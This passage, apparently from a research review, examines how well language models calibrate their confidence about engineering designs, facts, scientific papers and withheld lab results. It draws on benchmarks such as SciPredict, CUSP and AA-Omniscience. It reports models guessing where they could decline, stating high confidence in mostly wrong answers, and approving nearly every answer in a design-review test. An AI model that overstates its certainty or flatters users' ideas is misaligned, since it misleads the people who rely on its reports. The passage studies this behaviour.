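For example, a paper might mention "a thin coating" when the true thickness could equally well be any of eight values. That leaves 3 bits of uncertainty, so the error rate when guessing the thickness is at least 2 / log₂ 7, or 71%. The best possible guess is wrong seven times in eight, or 88%. A larger model can't do better from the same description, though its training data may include useful information from elsewhere.

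However, a model that lacks a detail can still be calibrated, even though it is less able to distinguish designs that will work from those that will not. If the battery works with two of the eight thicknesses and the builder picks one at random, 25% is the right forecast. The model becomes overconfident only if it makes a favourable assumption about the missing detail, such as that the builder will know which thickness to use.

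Researchers could test this by describing the same designs with and without the missing details. A calibrated model's forecasts should become less extreme when the details are removed, but should still match the success rate on average. Sehwag and colleagues ran similar experiments, in which giving models expert notes barely changed their confidence. This suggests that confidence does not closely follow how much relevant information a model has.

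### Many conditions at once

A design can look sound at every step and still have a poor chance of working. If it needs ten independent conditions to hold, and each has a 95% chance, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A model that checks a description one step at a time might find nothing to doubt and give the whole design a 90% chance. Small errors in the estimate for each condition also compound quickly. If each condition really has a 90% chance, the design has only about a 35% chance of working.

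Conditions in real designs often depend on each other, and this can change the result greatly even if each one still has a 95% chance:

| How the failures are related | Chance that all ten conditions hold |
|---|---|
| No two failures ever happen together | 50% |
| Failures are independent | 60% |
| A bad batch of material (4% chance) ruins all ten parts; other failures are independent | 86% |
| All ten conditions fail together or not at all | 95% |

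The first row could describe a design with trade-offs, where whatever makes one part fail protects the others, so the ten 5% risks add up to 50%. In the last two rows the failures overlap, so something goes wrong less often. In every case, the correct method is to multiply the chance that the first condition holds by the chance of each later condition given that all the earlier ones hold. Multiplying can also make a forecast too low if some of the listed conditions are not necessary, for example because the design has a backup pump.

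To test whether models make this mistake, researchers could ask for the probability of each condition and of the whole design, and then build the designs. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested a weaker requirement, that two things together cannot be more likely than either one alone. Five models broke this rule in 0% to 10% of cases. But a model could follow the rule and still give each of ten conditions 95% and the whole design 90%, which is far too high for the design unless most of the failures overlap.

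### Rewards for guessing and for pleasing people

Other proposed causes lie in how companies train and test models after the models have learned from text. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises a model's expected score. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that such scoring teaches models to guess when they should express uncertainty.

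Some tests now penalize wrong answers. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes one that gives full points for a right answer with high confidence, deducts the same number for a wrong one, and gives zero for "I don't know". If full points are one point and p is the chance of being right, a confident answer scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, which is better than "I don't know" only when p is above 50%. If a wrong answer lost nine points instead of one, p would have to be above 90%.

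Rewarding a model for guessing need not make it too optimistic about designs, because it can also guess confidently that a design will fail. It would lean towards predicting success if that had usually been the right answer in training. Training the same model with different rewards directly tests how they affect its confidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey of such work, reports that adding the Brier score to a reward for correct answers improves both accuracy and calibration. This supports the view that rewarding correctness alone contributes to poor calibration.

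Companies also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If people prefer confident answers or encouragement for their own ideas, a model could learn to sound more confident than the evidence justifies, and perhaps to approve weak research proposals.

Cho and Koshiyama looked for such a tilt in 60 everyday scenarios, such as whether someone passes an exam. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure, and calculated:

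skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

A model that gives 58% for success and 52% for failure has a skew of +10, which was GPT-5.4's average skew. Of 16 models, 14 were optimistic by this measure, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic. The scenarios had no real outcomes, so a skew shows that a model's two numbers conflict but not which is wrong.

The researchers also compared 11 models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. It raised the skew of all four Llama models by 15 to 41 points but lowered that of all five Qwen models by 6 to 16 points. The training includes more than human ratings, so the comparison does not isolate their effect. Flattery probably does not explain the optimism in these scenarios, because changing "a person" to "you" or "your friend" moved the results by less than 2 points in the two models tested. However, these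 scenarios differ from a user asking about their own design.

The same comparison casts some doubt on the argument about selective publication. Before chat training, when the models had learned mainly from text, six of the 11 were optimistic and five were pessimistic. If text alone made models optimistic, a larger majority should have been optimistic. However, the scenarios were not about technical designs, and several of these models often failed to give a usable answer.

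### Stated confidence as generated text

Vandeventer and colleagues, who all have ties to the company Duo Dimensio and argue for a different kind of model, make a more basic objection. A language model states its confidence by generating more text, and they argue that it has learned how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they express it.

Some findings fit this view. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) asked models to explain risks in words and concluded that the models lack a stable link between probabilities and wording. Omar et al. (2025) found that even the most accurate models were almost as confident in their wrong answers to medical questions as in their right ones.

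But a model's number can be informative regardless of how the model produced it. A weather forecaster's "70%" is also only words, and people judge it by how often it rains after such forecasts. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) similarly checked numbers that models wrote about clinical trials against the trials' results. Claude Sonnet 5 read each trial's registered plan and predicted the difference between the treated and comparison groups in the share of patients with a given outcome. Over 878 comparisons, its predictions had 57% less squared error than always predicting the average difference from earlier trials.

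Koyun then hid the treatment from the model, and the improvement fell to 46%. When Koyun swapped the labels of the two groups, 86% of the predictions changed sign. The predictions therefore depended on which treatment was being tested and didn't just imitate how such forecasts usually look. The model may have remembered some of the results, though. For 217 comparisons from trials that finished after the training cutoff of another model, Llama 3.1 70B, naming the treatment reduced that model's error by only 1%. The uncertainty ranges from a 10% increase in error to a 12% reduction, so this result can neither confirm nor rule out memorization.

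These predictions were effect sizes, not probabilities of success. Igoe and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their models' stated probabilities were coarse, with fewer than 100 distinct values, but they separated true hypotheses from false ones better than chance.

Vandeventer and colleagues accept that post-hoc recalibration can correct a model's confidence. Koyun's results give some reason to doubt that the correction still works on new kinds of cases. Ranking the predictions by their expected error helped to find the more accurate ones, but error limits set using earlier trials did not hold for later trials.

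### Whether a model could correct for selection

A model could in principle correct for selective publication, because researchers have written a great deal about it. Its training text probably includes reports of failed replications and the fact that over 90% of drugs entering clinical trials are never approved. In the battery example, a model that had learned that successes were eight times as likely as failures to be published could divide the published odds of 2 by 8, giving odds of 0.25, which correspond to the true success rate of 20%.

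The factor of eight is hard to work out from the papers, because 16 successes in 24 papers would also fit a true rate of 50% if successes were twice as likely to be published, or 67% if there were no selection. According to *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026), the share of all results that gets published cannot be determined from published data alone, so the paper estimates it from trial registries. But a list of attempts without their results would not be enough either. If a registry listed all 100 battery attempts this way, a reader would know that 76 were unpublished, but the number of successes could still be anywhere from 16 to 92.

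A general warning may not be enough to make a model discount by the right amount. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, about a third of its skew. When a scenario stated the actual success rate, all the models repeated it accurately, but copying a rate is much easier than combining it with evidence about a particular design. A model can also discount too much. Igoe and colleagues found low probabilities, which shows that learning from a literature full of successes does not always make a model too optimistic.

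## Confidence about what is already known or written

Many questions about a design already have written answers. An engineer planning a small hydroelectric plant might ask for the strength of a grade of concrete, the safety margin in a national standard, or the result of a published turbine test. A model may have learned the answer in training, and researchers can check its reply against the source. Answering these questions is easier than predicting whether the plant will work, so they provide a useful comparison for forecasts about designs.

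### Hard and easy questions

Models tend to change their confidence too little between easy and hard questions. Michael and colleagues, whose 11 models were overconfident by 9 points on average, committed themselves to a set of analyses before running their study, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results. Their six sets of questions included logic problems from the US law school admission test, reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, and the age-at-death questions, which they call LifeEval. Results for four of the models show how much the gap varied:

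| Model | Logic problems: confidence / accuracy | Reading questions: confidence / accuracy | LifeEval: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% / 36% | 79% / 93% | 60% / 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% / 45% | 83% / 99% | 50% / 54% |
| GPT-o3 | 82% / 97% | 76% / 98% | 54% / 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% / 97% | 93% / 99% | 53% / 54% |

GPT-4o and GPT-o3 stated similar confidence on the logic problems, but GPT-4o got about a third of them right and GPT-o3 nearly all, so GPT-4o was very overconfident and GPT-o3 was underconfident. Making a model more capable could therefore be enough to turn it from overconfident to underconfident. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably find most of these questions easy.

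Logic problems differ from reading questions in many ways besides difficulty. LifeEval varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same, by changing r, the number of years by which a guess may miss. For a guess of age k, US life tables give:

true chance = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person reaches age i, given their sex and current age, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The researchers can therefore compare each stated probability with a true probability without observing when each person dies.

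When the researchers cut the margin from 20 years to one, the true chance fell from 92.0% to 9.6%, but the models' average confidence fell only from 80.5% to 34.2%.

Some models hardly lowered their confidence as the questions became harder. Michael and colleagues calculated how fast each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls about as fast as the true chance, and a slope of 1 means that it barely falls. DeepSeek-R1's slope was 0.05 and Claude Haiku 3's was 1.00. Claude Haiku 3 guessed ages at death almost as well as the other models, but it underestimated how uncertain its guesses were. They had a 53% chance of being close enough on average, compared with 57% for the best possible guesses, while its average confidence was 80%.

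The life tables are public, so some models may have memorized them. An automated judge found clear signs of specific table values in 22% of all replies, and in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This could explain part of the advantage of models that reason before answering, but probably not all of it, because Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the reasoning models, showed clear signs in only one of 751 replies and had a calibration error of just 0.04. With the suspect replies left out, the models still tended to be most overconfident on the hardest questions.

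Psychologists have long known of the same tendency in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise. A forecaster who can't tell exactly how hard a question is will state something close to their usual confidence, which is too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones. An average such as 9 points therefore depends on the mix of questions. With more reading questions and fewer logic problems, the same models could have been underconfident on average.

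One of the six sets resembles a design review. Each model received a short passage, a question and an answer that the prompt falsely attributed to the model itself, and then stated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers chose the answers so that 52% were correct. GPT-o3's stated probabilities averaged 54%, but Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 96%, so it approved nearly everything. The false attribution may have contributed.

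### Engineering knowledge

Models also differ widely on engineering questions. Hu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models*, wrote 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese about subjects such as rivers, dams and power systems. Ten commercial models answered 74% to 80% of them correctly. The researchers then had two models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the smaller GLM-4-32B, rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

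GLM-4-32B rated 81% of its answers 5 out of 5, and 74% of those were right. Only 35% of the answers it rated 4 were right, so a user who took 4 out of 5 to mean an 80% chance of being right would badly overestimate them. The ratings still helped to separate better answers from worse ones.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was closer to calibrated. Its accuracy rose steadily from rating 3 to rating 5, though it was slightly overconfident in that range. At the lowest ratings, it was right more often than the ratings implied. But its average rating was 4.64 for right answers and 4.15 for wrong ones, so wrong answers still typically had high ratings. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model's larger size partly explains its better calibration. The comparison can't test this because it covers only two models, which also differ in many other ways.

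The models' knowledge was weakest in some of the areas that matter most for approving a design. The commercial models averaged 83% on power systems but 70% on industry standards. Larger models were 23 points more accurate than smaller ones on hydraulics but only 9 points on standards, probably because standards must be memorized and often change. Six of the ten commercial models also did worst on applied questions, such as why a turbine failed. The confidence curves combine all these subjects, so answers rated 5 could be more accurate in one subject than in another.

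### Guessing instead of declining

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a company that compares AI models, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health, software and engineering, and lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly:

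hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

In October 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A model that knows many facts is not necessarily good at admitting when it doesn't know something. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had a rate of 59%, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it gets right.

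The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, but about one in four of its complete answers was wrong, compared with about one in 14 for Gemini 4 Carbon. An engineer might prefer Claude Fable 5.1 if they check every answer and Gemini 4 Carbon if they can't.

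A hallucination rate does not measure calibration error, although The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* interpreted that model's rate of 88% as overconfidence. Suppose two models know the same things. Each has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of 100 questions and a 30% chance on the other 40. Both would state these chances correctly if asked, so both are perfectly calibrated. The first model answers everything and gets about 69 right and 31 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines. The second declines the 40 hard questions and gets 57 right and 3 wrong. Its rate is 3 wrong answers out of the 43 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 7%.

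The second model's rate would also stay at 7% if its stated confidence in the answers it gave were only 60%, which would be poor calibration. The rate measures the model's policy on when to answer, which depends partly on confidence and partly on what the developer rewards. Labelling a guess "30%" can make it useful to an engineer when it could otherwise be dangerous.

Developers can change this policy without teaching a model many new facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the rate in the cheaper line of models fell from 60% to 54% and accuracy rose by 8 points. These figures are from September, before the company removed questions that had become too easy, so they are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

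### Accounts of research papers

Models also answer too readily when users ask them about the scientific literature. *GIScholarBench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.3 on 10,865 papers about geographic information science, the study of maps and location data. The paper uses "overconfidence" to mean giving a complete and assertive answer when the content is wrong or unsupported. The researchers did not ask the models how confident they were, so the results do not measure calibration either.

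In one task, models had to give a paper's title from its DOI, a permanent identifier, or the DOI from the title. ChatGPT 5.3 did best, with an accuracy of 61% to 87% depending on the version of the task. The models rarely admitted that they did not know. Claude's accuracy at finding titles from DOIs fell from 48% to 28% when the prompt also included the abstract, the keywords and an instruction to check that the title fitted the abstract. With these prompts, models often wrote a title that fitted the abstract but was not the paper's. A consistency check can't catch an invented title that is consistent with everything in the prompt, or a coherent but false description of a design.

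These accuracies may be slightly too low, because Li and colleagues counted missing replies as wrong.

In another task, the models were given a paper and listed up to 20 papers that it cites or that cite it. Depending on the model and prompt, they found at least one correct paper for 70% to 97% of the given papers, but at least ten for only 8% to 61%. No model had more than 55% of its listed papers match the answer key. The unmatched papers were not necessarily invented, because the key contained only papers from the researchers' own collection, and for some given papers it had fewer than ten correct answers. But the rule for matching titles was loose and may have accepted some wrong ones. The first few suggestions are probably a good starting point for reading about an unfamiliar subject, but a long list needs checking.

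Even when a model finds the right paper, it may state the result too broadly. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries with the original papers and looked for three kinds of change: dropping the limits on who or what the finding covers, turning a past result into a present-tense general claim, and turning a description into advice. Most of the models made such changes even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones.

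A constructed example shows how a qualified result can become a recommendation:

- **Paper:** "In 12 small turbines running on clear mountain water, a ceramic coating reduced blade wear by 30% over one season."
- **Summary:** "A ceramic coating reduced blade wear by 30%."
- **General claim:** "Ceramic coatings reduce turbine wear."
- **Advice:** "Operators should coat their turbine blades."

The summary omits the sample, the setting and the duration. The general claim then extends the result to all turbines and all ceramic coatings. The advice also assumes that the coating is worth its cost, which the paper never tested. An engineer whose river carries sand might follow the advice and find that the coating chips within weeks. She would not have caught the problem by checking the numbers, because the 30% figure is correct.

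Such omissions also make calibration hard to measure. Suppose a model is 95% confident that the paper found ceramic coatings reduce turbine wear. A lenient grader would mark this correct because the paper does report less wear, while a strict grader would mark it wrong because it omits the conditions. If most of the model's summaries are like this, its 95% confidence could look well calibrated to the lenient grader and very overconfident to the strict one. The strict grade matters more to someone about to build something.

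### How readers interpret a model's wording

Most users never see a probability and judge how likely an answer is to be right from the way the model explains it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence. Participants read answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions with the models' default explanations, and tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

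The researchers then changed the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's internal confidence. People's confidence became more accurate, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of the original problem was therefore that the explanations did not convey useful information inside the model.

This means that a model can be well calibrated while its users are not. If a model's internal probability that a coating suits a river is 60%, but it writes three fluent paragraphs recommending the coating, the engineer may act as if the chance were 90%. A stated probability would at least give her something to compare with later results. The experiments used questions with known answers, and engineers may be more sceptical of advice in their own field. But a question about an untested design usually calls for a longer explanation than a question of fact, so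 the effect of length could be stronger for designs.

### From known facts to untested designs

Good calibration on recorded facts helps an engineer decide which inputs to check. Suppose a design relies on 20 values that a model has recalled from memory. The model is 99% confident in 15 of them and 80% confident in the other five. If the model is calibrated, the engineer should expect about 1.15 errors, 1.0 of them among those five. Looking up the five values would remove almost 90% of the expected errors.

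A design can fail even when the model has every input right. The models that Sehwag and colleagues tested knew most of the relevant background facts but rarely predicted the experimental results. A model's confidence in a fact can reflect how often and how consistently its training text stated that fact. Training text can't report the results for a turbine that nobody has run, so confidence that the turbine will work needs some other basis.

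LifeEval comes closer to forecasting whether a design will work. Nobody can look up when a particular person will die, but life tables show how long people of the same age and sex tend to live. A model that does well on LifeEval can turn such frequencies into a probability for a new case, which should help it forecast whether the next unit of a standard turbine will reach its rated output. If 970 of 1,000 earlier units did, 97% is a sensible forecast.

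For a turbine with a new blade shape, the model must also decide which earlier machines to compare it with. Perhaps only 40% of prototypes with new blades reached their rated output, compared with 97% of standard units. A model could know both figures exactly and still give an estimate 57 points too high because it treated the prototype as a standard unit. LifeEval does not test this choice, since its questions specify the right group of people.

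The hard-easy effect suggests which way some forecasts might err. If only 5% of designs work, "it will fail" is an easy answer and is right 95% of the time. A model that is underconfident on easy questions might be only 80% sure that each design will fail. That implies a 20% chance of working, four times the true rate. If 95% of the designs work, the same underconfidence would make the model too pessimistic. In both cases its probabilities would be too close to 50%. Whether models make this error with real designs depends on how well they recognize an easy case, and a question about a new design may give them fewer clues than a question about how long people live.

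## Predicting laboratory results that were withheld

In 2025, a research team compared two optical modulators, one containing lithium tantalate and the other lithium niobate. Optical modulators use a voltage to control the brightness of a light beam. The team set each one to a fixed operating point and measured how far its output drifted in 16 minutes. A language model can be asked to predict the drift from a description of how the team built and ran the devices, with the result withheld. The measured drift for lithium niobate was about 8 decibels.

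Sehwag and colleagues made this experiment one of the tasks in their test, SciPredict. A test with withheld results is closer to forecasting whether a design will work than a test of recorded facts is, because the model has to work out the answer from a description of the set-up. Such a test needs no new experiments, but good questions are expensive to write, and SciPredict took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000.

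### How results leak

The main weakness of such tests is that the result already exists. It may have been in the model's training data, perhaps in a preprint that came out months before the journal article, and a model with a search tool can look it up.

Researchers therefore try to use only results that became public after the models' training data ends. Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search and used papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. But they tested GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. According to Wu and colleagues, the later GPT-5.4 has a knowledge cutoff of August 2025, so GPT-5.2 may also have been trained on some of the papers. If it was, it gained little, because it scored only 21%, below several slightly older models.

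A question can also reveal the result. Wu and colleagues removed new method names and acronyms from their questions, since a name coined for a discovery would identify it. Reviewers of SciPredict rejected tasks whose set-up stated the answer. Subtler hints are harder to remove because question writers know the results when they choose what to ask about. One SciPredict task is to predict what X-ray measurements will show about the role of palladium oxide as an active catalyst. The measurements showed that it plays no direct role. A reader might guess that the finding was unexpected from the question's focus on the oxide.

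### Choosing between two abstracts

An early test, BrainBench, seemed to show that models were already better than scientists at predicting results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, paired the abstracts of real neuroscience studies with altered versions. Each altered version kept the background and methods but changed the result, sometimes only by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or switching the roles of two brain regions. The models and scientists had to pick the real abstract.

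Luo and colleagues report that fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Guessing would give 50%. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, the neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert in a question's subject reached 66%. Further training on neuroscience papers raised the accuracy of a version of Mistral from 83% to 86%.

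Nobody asked the models which abstract was real. The researchers instead calculated how surprising each version was to the model, using a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and the difference between the two perplexities as its confidence. In an illustration in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), the real abstract has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered one 2.173, so the model chooses the real one with a confidence of 0.714.

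Models were right more often when the gap was larger, so this kind of confidence helps distinguish right choices from wrong ones. However, a gap of 0.714 does not mean a 71% probability of being right.

Luo and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts and found none. They compared each text's perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it, because a text with much lower perplexity than its compressibility would suggest may have been in the training data.

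Even without memorization, picking the real abstract is easier than forecasting a result, because the full finding is already in one of the two versions and the model only has to judge which fits better. Scientists also write the background of an abstract after they know the result and tend to choose background that leads up to it. An altered result may therefore clash slightly with the sentences before it, and a careful reader could notice this while knowing little neuroscience. An engineer who asks about a new modulator has no finished abstract to offer, and more than two results are possible.

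A high score on BrainBench evidently doesn't require much ability to reason about an experimental set-up. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* trained small models on scientific text written backwards. One with 124 million parameters matched the human experts on BrainBench, and one with 774 million beat them. Models this small are very weak by current standards and would be of little use for planning an experiment. They must have learned detailed patterns in how neuroscientists report results, and some of those patterns probably reflect real regularities in the brain.

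The models' lead over neuroscientists also depended on who wrote the altered abstracts, and was smaller when GPT-4 wrote them than when experts did. For this reason, a later study, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used 100 pairs with altered versions by GPT-4, on which the models were still clearly ahead.

### SciPredict: forecasting from the set-up

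SciPredict removes most of these advantages. Its 405 tasks cover 33 subfields. Half of the tasks are in biology, and a quarter each are in physics and chemistry. In each task, a model must predict the outcome from a description of the set-up and the measurements. About 40% of the tasks are multiple choice with three or four options. In one, the model must predict whether white-faced or brown capuchin monkeys are more tolerant of each other and better at solving puzzles. Another 32% require a prediction in words, and 28% require a number, such as the drift of the modulator.

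For each task, the models also rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in their answer, how difficult the question was, and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. A separate group of scientists, three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own fields and gave the same ratings.

The overall scores, 14% to 26% for the 15 models and about 20% for the scientists, hide large differences between the formats:

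| Forecaster | Multiple choice: accuracy / average confidence | Words: accuracy / average confidence | Number: accuracy / average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 27% / 3.3 | 22% / 3.1 | 9% / 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% / 4.4 | 22% / 4.6 | 13% / 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34% / 3.8 | 18% / 3.7 | 14% / 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% / 4.0 | 17% / 3.8 | 13% / 2.8 |

If each multiple-choice question has one right option, random guessing would score 25% to 33%. The experts were therefore no better than guessing in this format, and the best model was only modestly better. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the same questions without the options, nearly all the models were less accurate. This is direct evidence that recognising an experiment's result is easier than predicting it.

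### How strict the grading was

These scores understate how well the models and the experts would forecast for many practical decisions. A numerical answer counts as correct only if it falls inside a range that experts set in advance. For the modulator, the original paper reported no margin of error, so the question writers allowed 10% either way, giving a range of 7.2 to 8.8 decibels. If a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and about two-thirds of the predictions are within a factor of two of the truth, only about 12% will be within 10% of it, which is close to what the models scored.

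Such a forecaster could still be useful. An engineer who needs a drift of less than 3 decibels would be right to reject lithium niobate because of a predicted drift of 12 decibels, even though that prediction would count as wrong on SciPredict. Whether a design works usually depends on whether the result is above or below some limit, which can be much easier to predict than the result itself.

The accepted ranges also differ in width between tasks. In a task about a light-sensitive electrode, the accepted answer is 0.0022 seconds, plus or minus 0.002. The top of that range is 21 times the bottom, compared with 1.2 times for the modulator.

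Each free-text answer was graded against one to ten criteria and had to meet all of them. One task was to predict how the unlearning of fear changed when researchers switched dopamine signals on or off in two parts of the mouse amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. That task had seven criteria, and a forecaster with an independent 80% chance of meeting each one would meet all seven only 21% of the time. With partial credit, Gemini 3 Pro's score on free-text questions rises from 22% to 38%.

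Gemini 3 Pro was both the grader and one of the models tested. Sehwag and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-5.2 and found no significant difference. This makes favouritism unlikely, but both models could still grade differently from a human expert.

### Ratings that did not separate right from wrong

The most important result is that the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence or feasibility rating they gave, even though they often rated their confidence 4 or 5. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to predict without the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered very feasible. Strict grading can explain low accuracy, but it can't easily explain why the models' accuracy didn't rise with their ratings.

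Sehwag and colleagues call this a difference in calibration. Strictly, it is a difference in discrimination, because a rating of 4 does not correspond to any particular probability. Still, high confidence seems unwarranted by any definition when four in five of the answers are wrong.

The averages in the table suggest that the confidence ratings carried some information. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave much lower ratings to numerical questions, and they did get fewer of these right. But this mostly reflected the difficulty of predicting exact numbers, which a user could have guessed. Both models were nearly as confident about answers in words as about multiple-choice answers, despite being right far less often. Average confidence is also a poor guide to which model is more accurate. Qwen 3 235B had an average rating of 4.7 and an accuracy of 17%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had an average of 3.3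 and an accuracy of 23%.

The experts answered only 82 of the 405 questions correctly, so at most about 100 questions can have had the feasibility rating at which they were 80% accurate. They also seem to have had access to the literature. In a printed example, an expert had to predict a ratio that physicists measured in collisions of gold nuclei. The expert cited specific graphs from an earlier run of the same experiment, predicted 0.4, and rated the question very feasible. The accepted range, which a question writer had read off a graph, was 0.25 to 0.40, so the answer only just counted as correct. The models could not search for precedents in this way. The experts may have done better partly because they knew when they had found a close precedent, and some might have come across the withheld result.

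However, the models were also more accurate on questions that the experts rated as more feasible to predict. A laboratory could therefore ask a scientist whether an outcome is predictable at all before deciding how much weight to give a model's prediction. The result also shows that some questions were more predictable than others, a difference that the models' own ratings largely failed to reflect.

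### Background notes

Expert-written notes raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, with gains ranging from 1.2 to 5.8 points. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 23.1% to 27.3%, while its average confidence rose only from 3.32 to 3.37. The human experts gained less than a point from the same notes, perhaps because they already knew most of what was in them.

Notes that the models wrote for themselves could lower their accuracy while raising their confidence. With its own notes, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 19.8% to 15.0% and its average confidence rose from 4.38 to 4.46. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 22.6% to 19.2%, and its confidence also rose slightly. The two strongest models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were exceptions whose accuracy stayed level or improved. A model that writes a page of background before judging a design may therefore become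 a little more confident without becoming more accurate.

Few of the wrong answers came from misunderstanding the task, according to a model used to classify them. Far more contained flawed reasoning or contradicted known facts, and 44% of the wrong answers expressed false certainty.

All of these results come from models released by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Sehwag and colleagues' leaderboard still listed only the same 15 models. Newer models would probably score higher, since accuracy on SciPredict correlates moderately (0.46) with accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. It is harder to guess whether their ratings would separate right answers from wrong ones.

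### CUSP: forecasting scientific advances

Wu and colleagues used a much larger set of events and asked for confidence as a number between 0 and 1, which makes calibration measurable. Their test, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, most of them from abstracts in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* and from popular papers on artificial intelligence. GPT-4o turned the abstracts into 17,429 questions, and Grok-3 checked them.

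There are four types of question. Yes-or-no questions ask whether someone will show a particular result by a given date. Multiple-choice questions ask which of four technical approaches will succeed. Open questions ask the model to propose an approach, and date questions ask when the advance will become public.

The answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" if the question describes the real finding. GPT-4o created the "no" questions by altering the finding, for example by raising a threshold or adding a condition. One real finding was that certain drugs strengthen the pain relief of morphine in mice without worsening its effects on breathing. In the altered question, the drugs do not strengthen the pain relief.

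The models could hardly tell real findings from altered ones. The table covers all the events, including those from before a model's knowledge cutoff.

| Model | "Yes" to real findings | "Yes" to altered findings | Yes-or-no: confidence / accuracy | Multiple choice: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 60% | 70% / 50% | 85% / 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 30% | 71% / 51% | 72% / 72% |
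| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 51% | 56% / 48% | 91% / 59% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 23% | 73% / 52% | 88% / 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18% | 22% | 71% / 52% | 84% / 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 91% | 76% / 45% | 82% / 43% |

All six models would have done better by always answering "no", which is right 57% of the time. They were overconfident in their answers, with expected calibration errors of 0.20 to 0.31, but they were not all biased towards predicting success. Llama 3.3 predicted that almost every outcome would occur, while GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B predicted that very few would.

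On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well calibrated, with calibration errors of about 0.03 and 0.01. The other four models were very overconfident. GPT-5.4 was about as confident as those four, but it was right much more often. Its good calibration may therefore come more from better answers than from a better sense of when it was wrong, so it could be overconfident on harder questions. Unlike GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also less confident than the other four models.

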